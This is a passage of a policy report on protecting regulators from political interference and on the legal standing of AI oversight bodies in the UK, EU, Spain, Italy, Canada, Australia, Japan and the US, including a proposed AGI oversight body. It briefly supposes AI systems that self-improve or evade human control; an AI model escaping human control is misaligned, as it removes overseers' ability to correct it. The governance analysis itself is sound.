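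On paper, EU law is the strongest barrier, since not even a two-thirds majority in the German parliament can take back the regulator's power over tariffs. But it works slowly, covers only the fields in which it demands independence, and protects regulators only while their country is a member. British regulators lost this protection when the United Kingdom left the EU.

### Licences and contracts

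Investment in Britain's telephone industry jumped in the decade after the country privatised its telephone company in 1984, as Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) pointed out in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*. This happened even though a single majority in the House of Commons could have rewritten the arrangement, a risk that might have been expected to keep investors away.

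*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that very different procedures could produce satisfactory results, provided that something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. In Britain, the telecommunications company's licence provided much of this restraint, because it contained the rules on prices and on competitors' access to the network, and the regulator could not change them alone.

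The regulator could change a condition if the company agreed. If the company refused, the regulator could refer the matter to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a separate competition body, and could impose a change only if the commission found that the existing terms worked against the public interest. Ministers could also block a change.

British Telecom's first licence limited the average price rise for its main services to inflation minus 3 percentage points. With inflation at 5%, prices could rise by 2%. Suppose a new government had wanted a limit of inflation minus 10, which would have forced prices down by 5%. The company would have refused, and the regulator would have had to persuade the commission. The limit did tighten over time, but Spiller and Vogelsang attribute this largely to growing competition and to better cost and demand conditions for the company.

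They describe the system as a set of weak safeguards that reinforce one another and depend on the British courts' habit of upholding contracts. They think it could survive changes of regulator and of government, as long as the new government did not stay in power too long. A party in power for a decade can appoint its own choices to the regulator and the competition commission, and it can always legislate. *UK utility regulation*, an article on the same theory, uses five court cases to examine how far licences constrain a regulator.

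Parliament can also take money from a company through taxation and leave its licence intact. After its 1997 victory, Labour charged the privatised utilities a one-off windfall tax of about £5 billion, which required neither the companies' consent nor a commission's approval.

The consent rule did not last either. The Communications Act 2003 replaced individual telephone licences with general conditions, and since 2011 Ofgem has been able to change energy licences without the company's agreement, although companies can appeal. Both changes followed EU directives that gave regulators more power by removing a protection that had reassured investors.

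Licences protected companies and the policy under which they had invested, but they did not stop a minister from replacing the regulator's head. A licence also lets the regulated company veto tougher rules, which helps a government that wants private investment but hinders one that wants to restrain the industry.

### Political cost

A government with enough votes to abolish a regulator may still leave it alone because abolition would cost too much. If water companies had to borrow £50 billion, and lenders who feared political interference charged an extra half a percentage point, the industry would pay £250 million more a year. Most of that would probably end up on customers' bills.

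That cost grows gradually, as companies replace old loans with new ones, while abolishing an unpopular regulator brings immediate political benefits. The cost should therefore restrain a government that expects to stay in office more than one that expects to leave soon. Political uncertainty gives governments a reason to insulate regulators, but it may also make them more careless with the regulators they inherit.

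Investors do not always object to interference. When Portugal's government overruled its energy regulator in 2006 and the regulator's head resigned, shares in the partly state-owned electricity company rose. Lenders dislike a government that holds prices down, but shareholders may welcome one that weakens safety or environmental rules. Fear of losing investors probably protects price regulators much better than it protects regulators that mainly cost companies money. That would fit Gilardi's finding that utility regulators have more formal independence than regulators of food, medicines and the environment.

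Fear of retaliation is the other political deterrent. In de Figueiredo's model, each party spares its rival's programmes so that the rival will spare its own. This works only if both sides have something to lose. In Hungary in 2026, Magyar had little to lose, because Fidesz had already put its allies in charge of most institutions and there were few agencies friendly to him for a future Fidesz government to punish. He also claimed that voters had given him a "clear, decisive mandate for systemic change". Abbott's ministers in Australia made a similar claim about the clean energy fund. Once a party has campaigned on abolishing an agency, keeping it becomes politically riskier than abolishing it.

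### When the protected body is the problem

All these barriers protect an agency whether or not it deserves to survive. The Centre for European Reform (2026) listed Hungarian institutions that Fidesz had filled with former politicians and loyal allies, including the central bank, the media authority and the State Audit Office. If Tisza had won an ordinary majority, the two-thirds laws would have kept those people in place in the name of independence. In Greece, the members appointed to the privacy authority in the disputed vote have the same constitutional protection as the members they replaced.

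A special-majority requirement is less of an obstacle to replacing a failing agency than a captured one. If a water regulator has plainly failed, the opposition may be as keen as the government to replace it, and two-thirds of parliament might agree. A party that has captured an agency gains from keeping it and will vote to do so. Entrenchment is therefore most harmful when the party that wrote the protective rules also chose the people those rules protect.

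Critics of the German ruling worried that nobody could correct the regulator. The law firm Becker Büttner Held warned that the energy regulator could become a "super-agency" that largely made and applied its own law, according to Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*. Ackerman, who favours independent experts, also thought that senior officials tend to cling to outdated ideas. German courts can still review the regulator's decisions, but they may have to accept a bad tariff method if it is lawful.

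One way to limit the damage is the rule in the Hungarian judgment, which allows a country to reorganise or replace an authority as long as the person in charge can finish the term. If Hungary had followed that rule, it would have waited until September 2014 to appoint a new head, a delay of less than three years. Shorter terms would reduce the delay but would also let a new government install its own people sooner.

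Courts can deal with serious misconduct in the meantime. The Court of Justice can remove the EU's own data protection supervisor early for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. The Parliament, the member governments or the Commission must ask the Court to act, so none of them can dismiss the supervisor alone. This procedure works against a corrupt official but does little about one who obeys the law and quietly favours a party.

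A country could also delay repeal instead of forbidding it. Ackerman notes that most American states let legislators propose a change to the state constitution only with a supermajority or in successive sessions. A country could require two successive parliaments to vote for a regulator's abolition. If two parties are evenly matched, a hostile party has a 50% chance of winning the next election but only a 25% chance of winning the next two. If both parties wanted to close the agency, they could do so after a single election. The drawback is that a harmful regulator could survive for a whole parliament after most people had stopped supporting it. A Westminster parliament would also struggle to entrench such a rule, since the first hostile majority could repeal the two-vote requirement along with the regulator.

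## The legal footing of AI oversight bodies in parliamentary systems

Tony Abbott's government could close Australia's Climate Commission the day after taking office because no Act of Parliament had created it. Most public bodies that test advanced AI for parliamentary governments are vulnerable for the same reason. The European Commission's AI Office is the main exception, because an EU regulation lets the Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn, but nothing protects the office from the Commission.

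### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without an Act of Parliament, and it became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Labour ministers gave it its current name in February 2025. When Andy Burnham abolished the department in July 2026, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* In October its website still described it as a directorate of the abolished department.

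Ministers needed no vote for either change, because Parliament had never given AISI any legal functions. A later prime minister could also merge it with another unit or close it without a vote.

No Act sets out who appoints AISI's leaders, how long they serve or why they may be removed, so these matters are left to ministers and ordinary employment rules. Ian Hogarth is the chair. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that the official Ollie Ilott leads the taskforce, a unit in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI's vice-chair therefore also works for the prime minister's own team, which gives her influence but little distance from him.

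The government funds AISI. The latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Ministers can change AISI's share of such funding without amending any law.

AISI cannot stop a release or make a company hand over a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, so even a legal right of access would depend partly on how much they wanted to sell in Britain.

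The lack of a legal right to access matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a company that refused access could keep AISI from examining a new level of cyber ability for about half a year, until an open model caught up.

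The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes research but, unlike Ofgem, has no statutory duty to report to Parliament. In late November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about growing risks, including AI systems that might soon improve themselves with little human involvement. The letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) was published because Burnham asked for it to be. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and work with AISI. These were requests, and a prime minister with other priorities could drop them. According to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, AI had seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office four months earlier.

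### Two committees call for a regulator

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. British law mostly applies to AI when somebody uses it, so responsibility falls on users more than on designers. The committee added in its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that no regulator can test a system before release or prevent its release.

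According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wanted the new body to be able to:

- test AI systems and approve high-risk uses in advance;
- stop a launch, or order a product's withdrawal, if the risks are unacceptable;
- issue mandatory codes of practice and punish companies that break them;
- order remedies for individuals without prohibitive costs.

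It also wanted to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. Some AI activities would be illegal, including the development of systems such as AGI that might evade human control. The regulator would be close to an AGI oversight body, but its job would be to prevent AGI from being built rather than to supervise its use.

The committee asked for an independent, statutory body, but that description leaves open most of the details that determine how far ministers can control it. Ofgem, for example, is independent and statutory, yet a minister appoints its chairman.

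The business committee reached a similar conclusion in November. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reported that the committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. A new government might therefore weaken the rules by accepting more risk, without removing the regulator or its head.

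Existing regulators were less keen on a single new body. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In February 2026 the equality, data protection and communications regulators told the Joint Committee that they preferred a body to coordinate their work, since AI is used in so many fields. They also said that a lack of money limited them more than a lack of legal powers. The equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35% cut. These regulators have an interest in keeping their own roles, and they admitted that they cannot approve or refuse AI products in advance. But a new AI regulator would face the same funding risk, because a government can weaken even a statutory body by never raising its budget.

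### The government's answer and the parties' positions

The government missed its two-month deadline for replying to the Joint Committee. Its eventual response did not commit to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or a statute for AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The government said only that it would keep the current framework under review. In a letter to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, had already written that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration.

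Labour's manifesto had promised binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. In January 2025 the government also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen voluntary collaboration with developers, so the statute might not have included a power to demand models. By May 2026 Narayan was telling the Commons that the government relied on AISI's expertise, a growing AI assurance industry and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief.

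This retreat fits Moe's theory poorly. Labour made its promise around the time of a landslide victory, then backed away when it was trailing Reform UK in the polls and had more to gain from protecting AISI from a successor government. It may value good relations with AI companies more than that protection, or see little difference between its plans for AISI and Reform's. If Boylan is right that leaders insulate agencies late in their terms, Labour could still change its mind before the next election.

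Much of the pressure for a law comes from Labour's own side. Labour has six of the 12 members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, with three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one peer who belongs to no party. It has seven of the 11 on the business committee, with two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. However, committee members' views do not bind their parties. The last Conservative government decided in 2023 against a dedicated AI regulator or statute. The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto called for a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several attempts by individual members of parliament to curb AI. Such bills seldom become law without government support.

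### The European AI Office

The European Commission created the European AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside its department for digital policy. The Commission appoints the Office's director without a fixed term and funds the Office from its own budget. EU staff rules let the Commission retire a director in the interests of the service without proving misconduct.

The EU AI Office's powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 88 gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

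Enforcement can go through several stages:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents and information (Article 91).
2. If these are not enough, or it suspects a risk on the scale of the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
3. It can tell the company to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
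4. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. These powers cover models on the EU market, so they are of little use against a company that develops a dangerous system and keeps it for its own use outside Europe.

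The EU AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not as a separate body. The Commission could therefore break up the office and still hold the legal powers the Act gives it. Removing those powers would require a change to EU law, which the Commission cannot make alone.

Commissioners can still shape how the office uses these powers, and a new Commission takes over every five years. The office must promote European AI as well as regulate it, the same double role that Britain's agriculture ministry once had with food.

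### National authorities in Spain and Italy

The AI Act leaves most other enforcement to national authorities. Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one authority that supervises the market and at least one that oversees the organisations certifying AI products. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them enough money, staff and equipment. If a system is dangerous, the market authority can require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system from the national market (Article 79).

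Article 70 of the AI Act requires less independence of AI oversight bodies than EU law requires of data protection authorities. Data protection authorities must act with "complete independence", their members must serve at least four years, and governments can dismiss members only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Article 70 sets no rules on terms or dismissal. The AI Act is stricter about some sensitive uses, such as police biometric systems, which must be overseen by a data protection authority or an authority with equivalent safeguards.

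Spain created its AI oversight agency, AESIA, by royal decree in August 2023, after parliament authorised it. Under the authorising law, the agency is to be independent of the rest of the public administration. But its chair is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a member of the government, so the chair changes whenever the government replaces the secretary of state. The governing council chooses the director on the chair's proposal. The cabinet can rewrite the agency's rules by another royal decree.

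Italy assigned AI oversight to two existing agencies in a law of September 2025. The National Cybersecurity Agency supervises the market and the Agency for Digital Italy handles certification, while financial regulators keep their own sector. The prime minister appoints and dismisses the head of the cybersecurity agency after the cabinet discusses it. The head serves for up to four years and can be reappointed for up to four more. The state budget funds the agency.

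The first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, Roberto Baldoni, resigned in March 2023, less than five months after Giorgia Meloni's government took office. The government replaced him with Bruno Frattasi, a senior state official. Under Hanretty and Koop's measure, this counts as a change of head within six months of a change of government.

Italy scores well for formal independence in other sectors, but it put AI oversight under the prime minister when it could have chosen a better protected body. Its data protection authority told the government and parliament in 2024 that it had the expertise and independence for the job. The two chambers of parliament elect the authority's four members for a single seven-year term. Italy's competition authority also has strong protection. Article 70 is loose enough that Italy's choice may be lawful, although officials in Brussels had argued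 during the drafting that supervisors of law enforcement AI needed the independence of a data protection authority.

### Canada, Australia and Japan

Canada opened an AI Safety Institute inside its industry ministry in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years but no statute establishing it. The government's bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025, when the governor general ended the parliamentary session at the prime minister's request. In May, Mark Carney's government appointed the country's first AI minister, who promised to put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

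In November 2025, Australia's Labor government announced an AI safety institute with A$29.9 million in funding, to open in the industry department in early 2026. A year earlier, the government had consulted on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI and on a possible AI Act. Its national plan, published in December 2025, relied on existing laws instead and gave the institute the role of advising ministers and regulators.

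Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation under the economy ministry. The economy minister appoints the agency's head, and several ministries share in the institute's work. A 2025 law on AI created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet. The law lets the government investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but it contains no fines and no power to halt a system. It strengthens the cabinet's role and does nothing to insulate the institute, which tests models, from political control.

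The table shows each body's legal position when it was founded, except for the powers to halt a system, which the AI Act later gave to the European, Spanish and Italian bodies.

| Body | Founding instrument | Who chooses the head | Fixed term in law | Power to halt a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision, 2023 | Ministers | None | None |
| European AI Office | Commission decision, 2024 | Commission | None | Yes, for general-purpose models |
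| Spain's AESIA | Royal decree, 2023 | Governing council, on the chair's proposal | None | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Italy's cybersecurity agency | Decree-law, 2021 | Prime minister | Up to four years | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Canada's institute | Ministers' decision, 2024 | Industry ministry | None | None |
| Australia's institute | Ministers' decision, 2025 | Industry department | None | None |
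| Japan's institute | Ministers' decision, 2024 | Public corporation under the economy ministry | None | None |

Four of the seven bodies cannot halt an AI system, and none of those four has a basis in an Act of Parliament, so their governments could close them without a vote. But they have so little power that a hostile successor government may have no strong reason to close them.

### Two bodies on the independence index

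The scores below estimate how AISI and the European AI Office would do on Gilardi's index. The law gives neither body a management board, so the totals average the other four groups of questions.

| Group of questions | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Head: term; who appoints; dismissal; other government jobs; renewal; required to be independent | 0, 0, 0.33, 0, 0, 0; average 0.06 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.50, 0, 0; average 0.13 |
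| Relations: declared independent; duties to the executive; duties to parliament; who can overturn decisions | 0, 0, 1, 0; average 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 0; average 0.25 |
| Money and organisation: source of funds; control of budget; internal structure; staffing | 0, 0, 0, 0; average 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0; average 0 |
| Regulatory powers | 0 (advice only) | 0.25 (shared with the executive) |
| Total | 0.08 | 0.16 |

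Both totals are far below Ofgem's 0.64 and the average of 0.41 for Gilardi's 106 cases. Under Gilardi's own convention, AISI would score 0 because it is part of a ministry.

AISI gets 0.33 on dismissal because the law has no rule on it, and the index scores the lack of a rule higher than a rule that lets ministers dismiss the head at will. The European director gets 0 because the staff rules allow early retirement at the Commission's discretion. The director gets 0.25 on appointment because the whole Commission makes the choice instead of one minister, and 0.50 on outside work because EU officials need permission for it.

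Most of AISI's score comes from one question, on which the index gives full marks to a body with no duty to report to parliament, on the reasoning that it answers to nobody there. AISI has no such duty, but only because it answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament for it. Without that question, which Hanretty and Koop also dropped, AISI would score 0.01 and the European office 0.09.

The score for the European office's powers is debatable. If the Commission were counted as the regulator, it would score 1 on that question because it has sole authority over general-purpose models, and the total would rise to 0.34. Both bodies would still score well below Ofgem, and the index would not reflect the largest difference between them, which is that only the European body can have a model taken off the market.

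## Which systems could insulate an AGI oversight body

None of the bodies that test advanced AI for parliamentary governments could stop its own government from building AGI. A body with that power would come under pressures that energy and telecoms regulators rarely face, so the evidence about those regulators only partly applies to it.

### How AGI oversight differs from utility regulation

When Ofgem limits what an energy company may charge, ministers themselves lose little. But an AGI project could belong to the state or to a defence contractor. A body with the power to halt it would constrain the government that created the body, as well as any successor, from the first day.

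The earlier worked example of a legal shield shows why a government might refuse one. With a gain of 10 from binding a successor, a self-binding cost of 3 and a set-up cost of 1, the shield was worth 2.0 at an even election and a 90% chance of survival. If the government has its own AGI project and the cost of self-binding rises to 10, the shield is worth 4.5 − 5 − 1 = −1.5, and the government should build it only if its chance of losing office is above about 58%. But a party that fears what its rivals would do with AGI might put the gain from binding them at 30, which makes the shield worth 7.5 even at the higher self-binding cost. The numbers are invented, but the choice seems to depend on whether politicians fear a rival's control of AGI more than they value their own.

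Even a government that sincerely wants a limit may later abandon it. Gilardi recounts an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in which a government announces that it will not protect houses built on a flood plain. People who doubt the announcement build there anyway, and the government then prefers to protect them. A government might likewise promise to stop its AGI project if safety tests go badly. By the time they do, it might have spent billions and a rival country might be close behind. If developers expect the government to continue anyway, the promise will do little to slow them down.

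The nearest precedents for a state-run AGI project are nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered submarines, and they are discouraging. Governments have either given the overseer little power or kept it under the minister responsible for the programme. Britain's civilian nuclear regulator licenses the sites where the country builds its warheads, but the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees the weapons programme itself, is part of the Ministry of Defence. Australia passed an Act in 2024 to create a regulator for its planned nuclear-powered submarines. That regulator answers to the defence minister, who is also responsible for the agency buying the submarines. The United States has had a separate safety board for its nuclear weapons plants since 1988, but the board can only make recommendations to the energy secretary.

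Investors would also offer less protection. Utility investors are reassured by an independent regulator, but a halt order would cost investors in an AI company money, and they would probably welcome the end of the body that issued it. Insurers might partly replace them. American law has required nuclear operators to carry private insurance since 1957, and according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), insurers will probably raise premiums now that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost its independence. AI developers have no comparable duty to carry insurance.

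Brief lapses also matter more for an AGI oversight body than for a regulator like Ofgem. If a new government overrules Ofgem for three months, customers pay the wrong price for three months and a later government can correct it. If a developer gets a halt lifted for three months, it might finish training a model and release it, and nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. Suppose a hostile government has a 10% chance each quarter of getting the halt lifted. The halt then has a 19% chance of lasting a four-year term, compared with 72% if the quarterly chance is 2%. The rough figure of 77% for British regulators surviving a five-year parliament does not count such lapses.

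Governments have also been less willing to insulate safety regulators. The food, medicines and environment regulators Gilardi studied had about half the independence of the utility regulators, and *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority* notes that nuclear safety agencies also tend to be less independent and less powerful than regulators in other sectors. However, Gilardi mentions that governments may also create independent regulators to shift the blame for failures. A government that expects AI accidents may create an oversight body for this reason, but the motive gives it little reason to obey that body once a halt becomes expensive.

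### Emergency and national security powers

Ministers can often act in the name of national security without a regulator's consent. In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, on national security grounds, and the minister need not publish a direction if doing so would harm national security. An older law, section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, let ministers give telephone companies secret directions. British intelligence agencies used these directions to collect phone records in bulk for more than a decade, even though the industry had an independent regulator throughout, and the government did not admit this until November 2015.

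The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes further, letting ministers make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within a week, and they expire after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it to lift an AI halt, they would have to argue that the halt was causing the emergency, perhaps because a hostile country was about to overtake Britain. The courts could review that claim.

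Germany's constitution is stricter. Parliament can declare a state of defence only if an armed attack has begun or is imminent, so a race to build AGI would not qualify. The declaration also needs two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag, the lower house, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A member state could therefore take a project outside the Act by making it purely military. National governments insisted on keeping control of security, and they would probably insist on the same for an AGI oversight body.

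A founding law could narrow these gaps by explicitly covering state projects and by requiring ministers to inform a parliamentary committee whenever they override the body. Ministers could still override it openly, but doing so in secret would be harder.

### Japan's nuclear regulator under a pro-nuclear government

Japan has the closest real case of a safety regulator holding up something a new government wanted. Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Yurman (2012), in *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*, reported that it began work on 19 September 2012, before parliament had approved its five commissioners. Its chairman said that no reactor would restart until the authority had written and applied its own safety rules. The pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party returned to government that December intending to restart the reactors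 quickly.

The party and its coalition partner won the upper house in July 2013, which gave them control of both chambers. Many people thought the restarts were assured, but Vivoda and Graetz (2015) found that the authority stood firm against pressure from ministers and industry. Koppenborg (2021), in *Nuclear Restart Politics*, counted only six reactors in operation in 2020. For most of this period the government had the votes to rewrite the authority's founding law, but it did not do so.

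Ministers did use appointments to influence the regulator. Common Dreams (2014) reported that in May 2014 the government announced it would replace an outspoken critic of the nuclear industry with a strong supporter of nuclear power when the critic's term ended. This matches the European evidence on vacancies, but reactor restarts remained slow for years afterwards.

One likely reason is that the reactors were already off. Utilities needed the authority's approval to switch them on, so a government that weakened, delayed or paralysed the authority would have left them shut. A body that must order each dangerous project to stop is in a worse position, because ministers gain whenever it fails to act. AGI developers should therefore need a licence before they begin, and the oversight body should also be able to halt them later.

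*Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority* gives much of the credit to the regulator's in-house expertise and its independence from the rest of the bureaucracy, while *Nuclear Restart Politics* attributes the delay partly to a large rise in lawsuits by citizens. Lawsuits do not depend on the regulator's courage, and an AGI law could copy this safeguard by giving outsiders the right to challenge a decision to lift a halt. The Athens Bar Association lacked such standing in the dispute over Greece's privacy authority.

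The comparison has limits. Japanese voters had watched a reactor accident force people from their homes, and no AI disaster has yet done anything similar. Reactors are also few, large and impossible to hide. The resistance did not last indefinitely either, and E&E News' *As wars throttle gas, Japan is embracing nuclear* reported the opening of the 16th reactor since the accident. In January 2026 the Japanese campaign group CNIC questioned the authority's independence from the companies it regulates, in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence*.

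### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The leaders of an American AGI regulator would probably have no protection from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. He identified three of the commission's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in federal court. A body that ordered a company to stop training a model would almost certainly use at least one of these powers.

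On the same day as that ruling, the Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to keep Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) doubts that the Court has settled the constitutional question even for the Federal Reserve. The exception rests on the central bank's resemblance to two banks that Congress chartered in the republic's early decades, and an AI regulator has no comparable predecessor. The Court also left open the status of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges are outside the main federal judiciary.

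For AI, the most useful legal opening is for bodies that only investigate. The Court contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which may only help Congress legislate. Congress might therefore still be able to protect an inspector who examines AGI projects and reports to it, but probably not an official who can order those projects to stop. No court has ruled on an AI oversight body designed this way.

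If the state ran the project, the president would control both the project and its regulator. Congress tried to prevent this with nuclear power. In 1974 it split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An essay in The Regulatory Review reports that President Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before the Supreme Court ruled, and had issued several executive orders aimed at the agency. It argues that accidents are now more likely, since the president wants reactors licensed faster and commissioners know that he can dismiss them. It is too early for evidence on accident rates.

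The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by changing how agencies make decisions. A commission might need a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from outside the president's party. But a president can defeat a minimum by firing members. The removal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board with too few members to decide cases for most of that year. Such a rule would help an AGI body if developers needed its approval to begin, but would make the body easier to disable if it had to vote to stop them.

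### Who could undo the body in each system

The table assumes that each system has given the body a founding statute or treaty, fixed terms for its leaders and protection from dismissal over policy. The last condition no longer holds in the United States.

| System | Abolish the body | Replace its leaders | Cut its budget | Override it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster system with a weak second chamber (Britain) | House of Commons majority; the Lords can delay by about a year | Ministers, when terms end | Treasury and House of Commons | Ministers, for up to 30 days; Parliament, by a fast Act |
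| Australia | Majorities in both houses | Ministers, when terms end | Government proposes; Senate can reject | Ministers, mainly under powers that an Act already gives them |
| Germany | Bundestag majority, sometimes with the Bundesrat | Cabinet, when terms end | Bundestag majority | Minister, by instruction, unless the statute forbids it |
| Constitutionally protected authority (Greece) | Two successive parliaments, one of them by three-fifths | Cross-party conference, by three-fifths | Ordinary majority, unless the constitution guarantees funds | Government, under the constitution's own emergency rules |
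| Separate EU agency | Commission proposal, European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments | Usually a board of governments and the Commission | European Parliament and governments | Member state, by treating its project as a security matter |
| Treaty body | Member states together | Member states, by vote | Member states, by withholding payments | Any member state, by leaving or by refusing inspectors |
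| United States | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | President, at any time; the Senate confirms successors | Congress | President, by dismissing members |

The columns on abolition, leaders and budgets describe laws that governments have used against real agencies. The last column relies mostly on analogy, since no government has yet used emergency powers against an AI regulator.

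Constitutionally protected authorities have the best record of binding sitting governments. South Africa's constitution protects its Public Protector, who investigates misconduct by the state and can be removed only by a two-thirds vote in parliament. In 2014 the Public Protector found that President Jacob Zuma had benefited unduly from public spending on his private home and told him to repay part of it. He ignored this until the Constitutional Court held in March 2016 that her instructions were binding, and he paid later that year. The sum was small, but a government would resist much harder if the order stopped a project it thought vital to its defence. The same protection also makes poor appointees hard to remove. Parliament did not remove Zuma's next choice for the office until 2023, after courts had set aside several of her reports.

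Treaty bodies are less insulated than they look, because a government can usually leave one even though it cannot abolish it alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal the next month. Member states can also remove a body's head. In April 2002 the members of the chemical weapons inspectorate voted, at American urging, to remove its director-general, José Bustani, less than a year into his second term. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return. In Britain, a treaty has force in domestic law only through an Act of Parliament, which the next majority could repeal.

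### Lifting a halt order within three months

Suppose a statutory body has ordered a company to stop training a model that the body thinks could escape human control. An election brings in a government that promised to lift the order and wants to do so within three months. The body refuses to withdraw the order, and the law gives ministers no power to overrule it.

In Britain the government would need a short Act declaring that the order no longer had effect. Parliament can pass one in a day, and no rule or court prevents a government from rushing it through. DW reported that both Houses approved a law on Saturday 12 April 2025 allowing a minister to direct the board and workforce of a steel company. The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the minister direct any steel undertaking in this way by giving notice. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* called passing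 the law this way highly abnormal, because Parliament had not been recalled on a Saturday since 1982 and had last rushed a bill through in one day in December 2020.

The Lords could make the government miss its deadline by rejecting the bill, because the Commons could override them only after about a year. By convention, though, the Lords do not block a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto, so a party that campaigned against the halt would probably have its Act within weeks. Without such a promise, passing the Act within three months would be much less certain.

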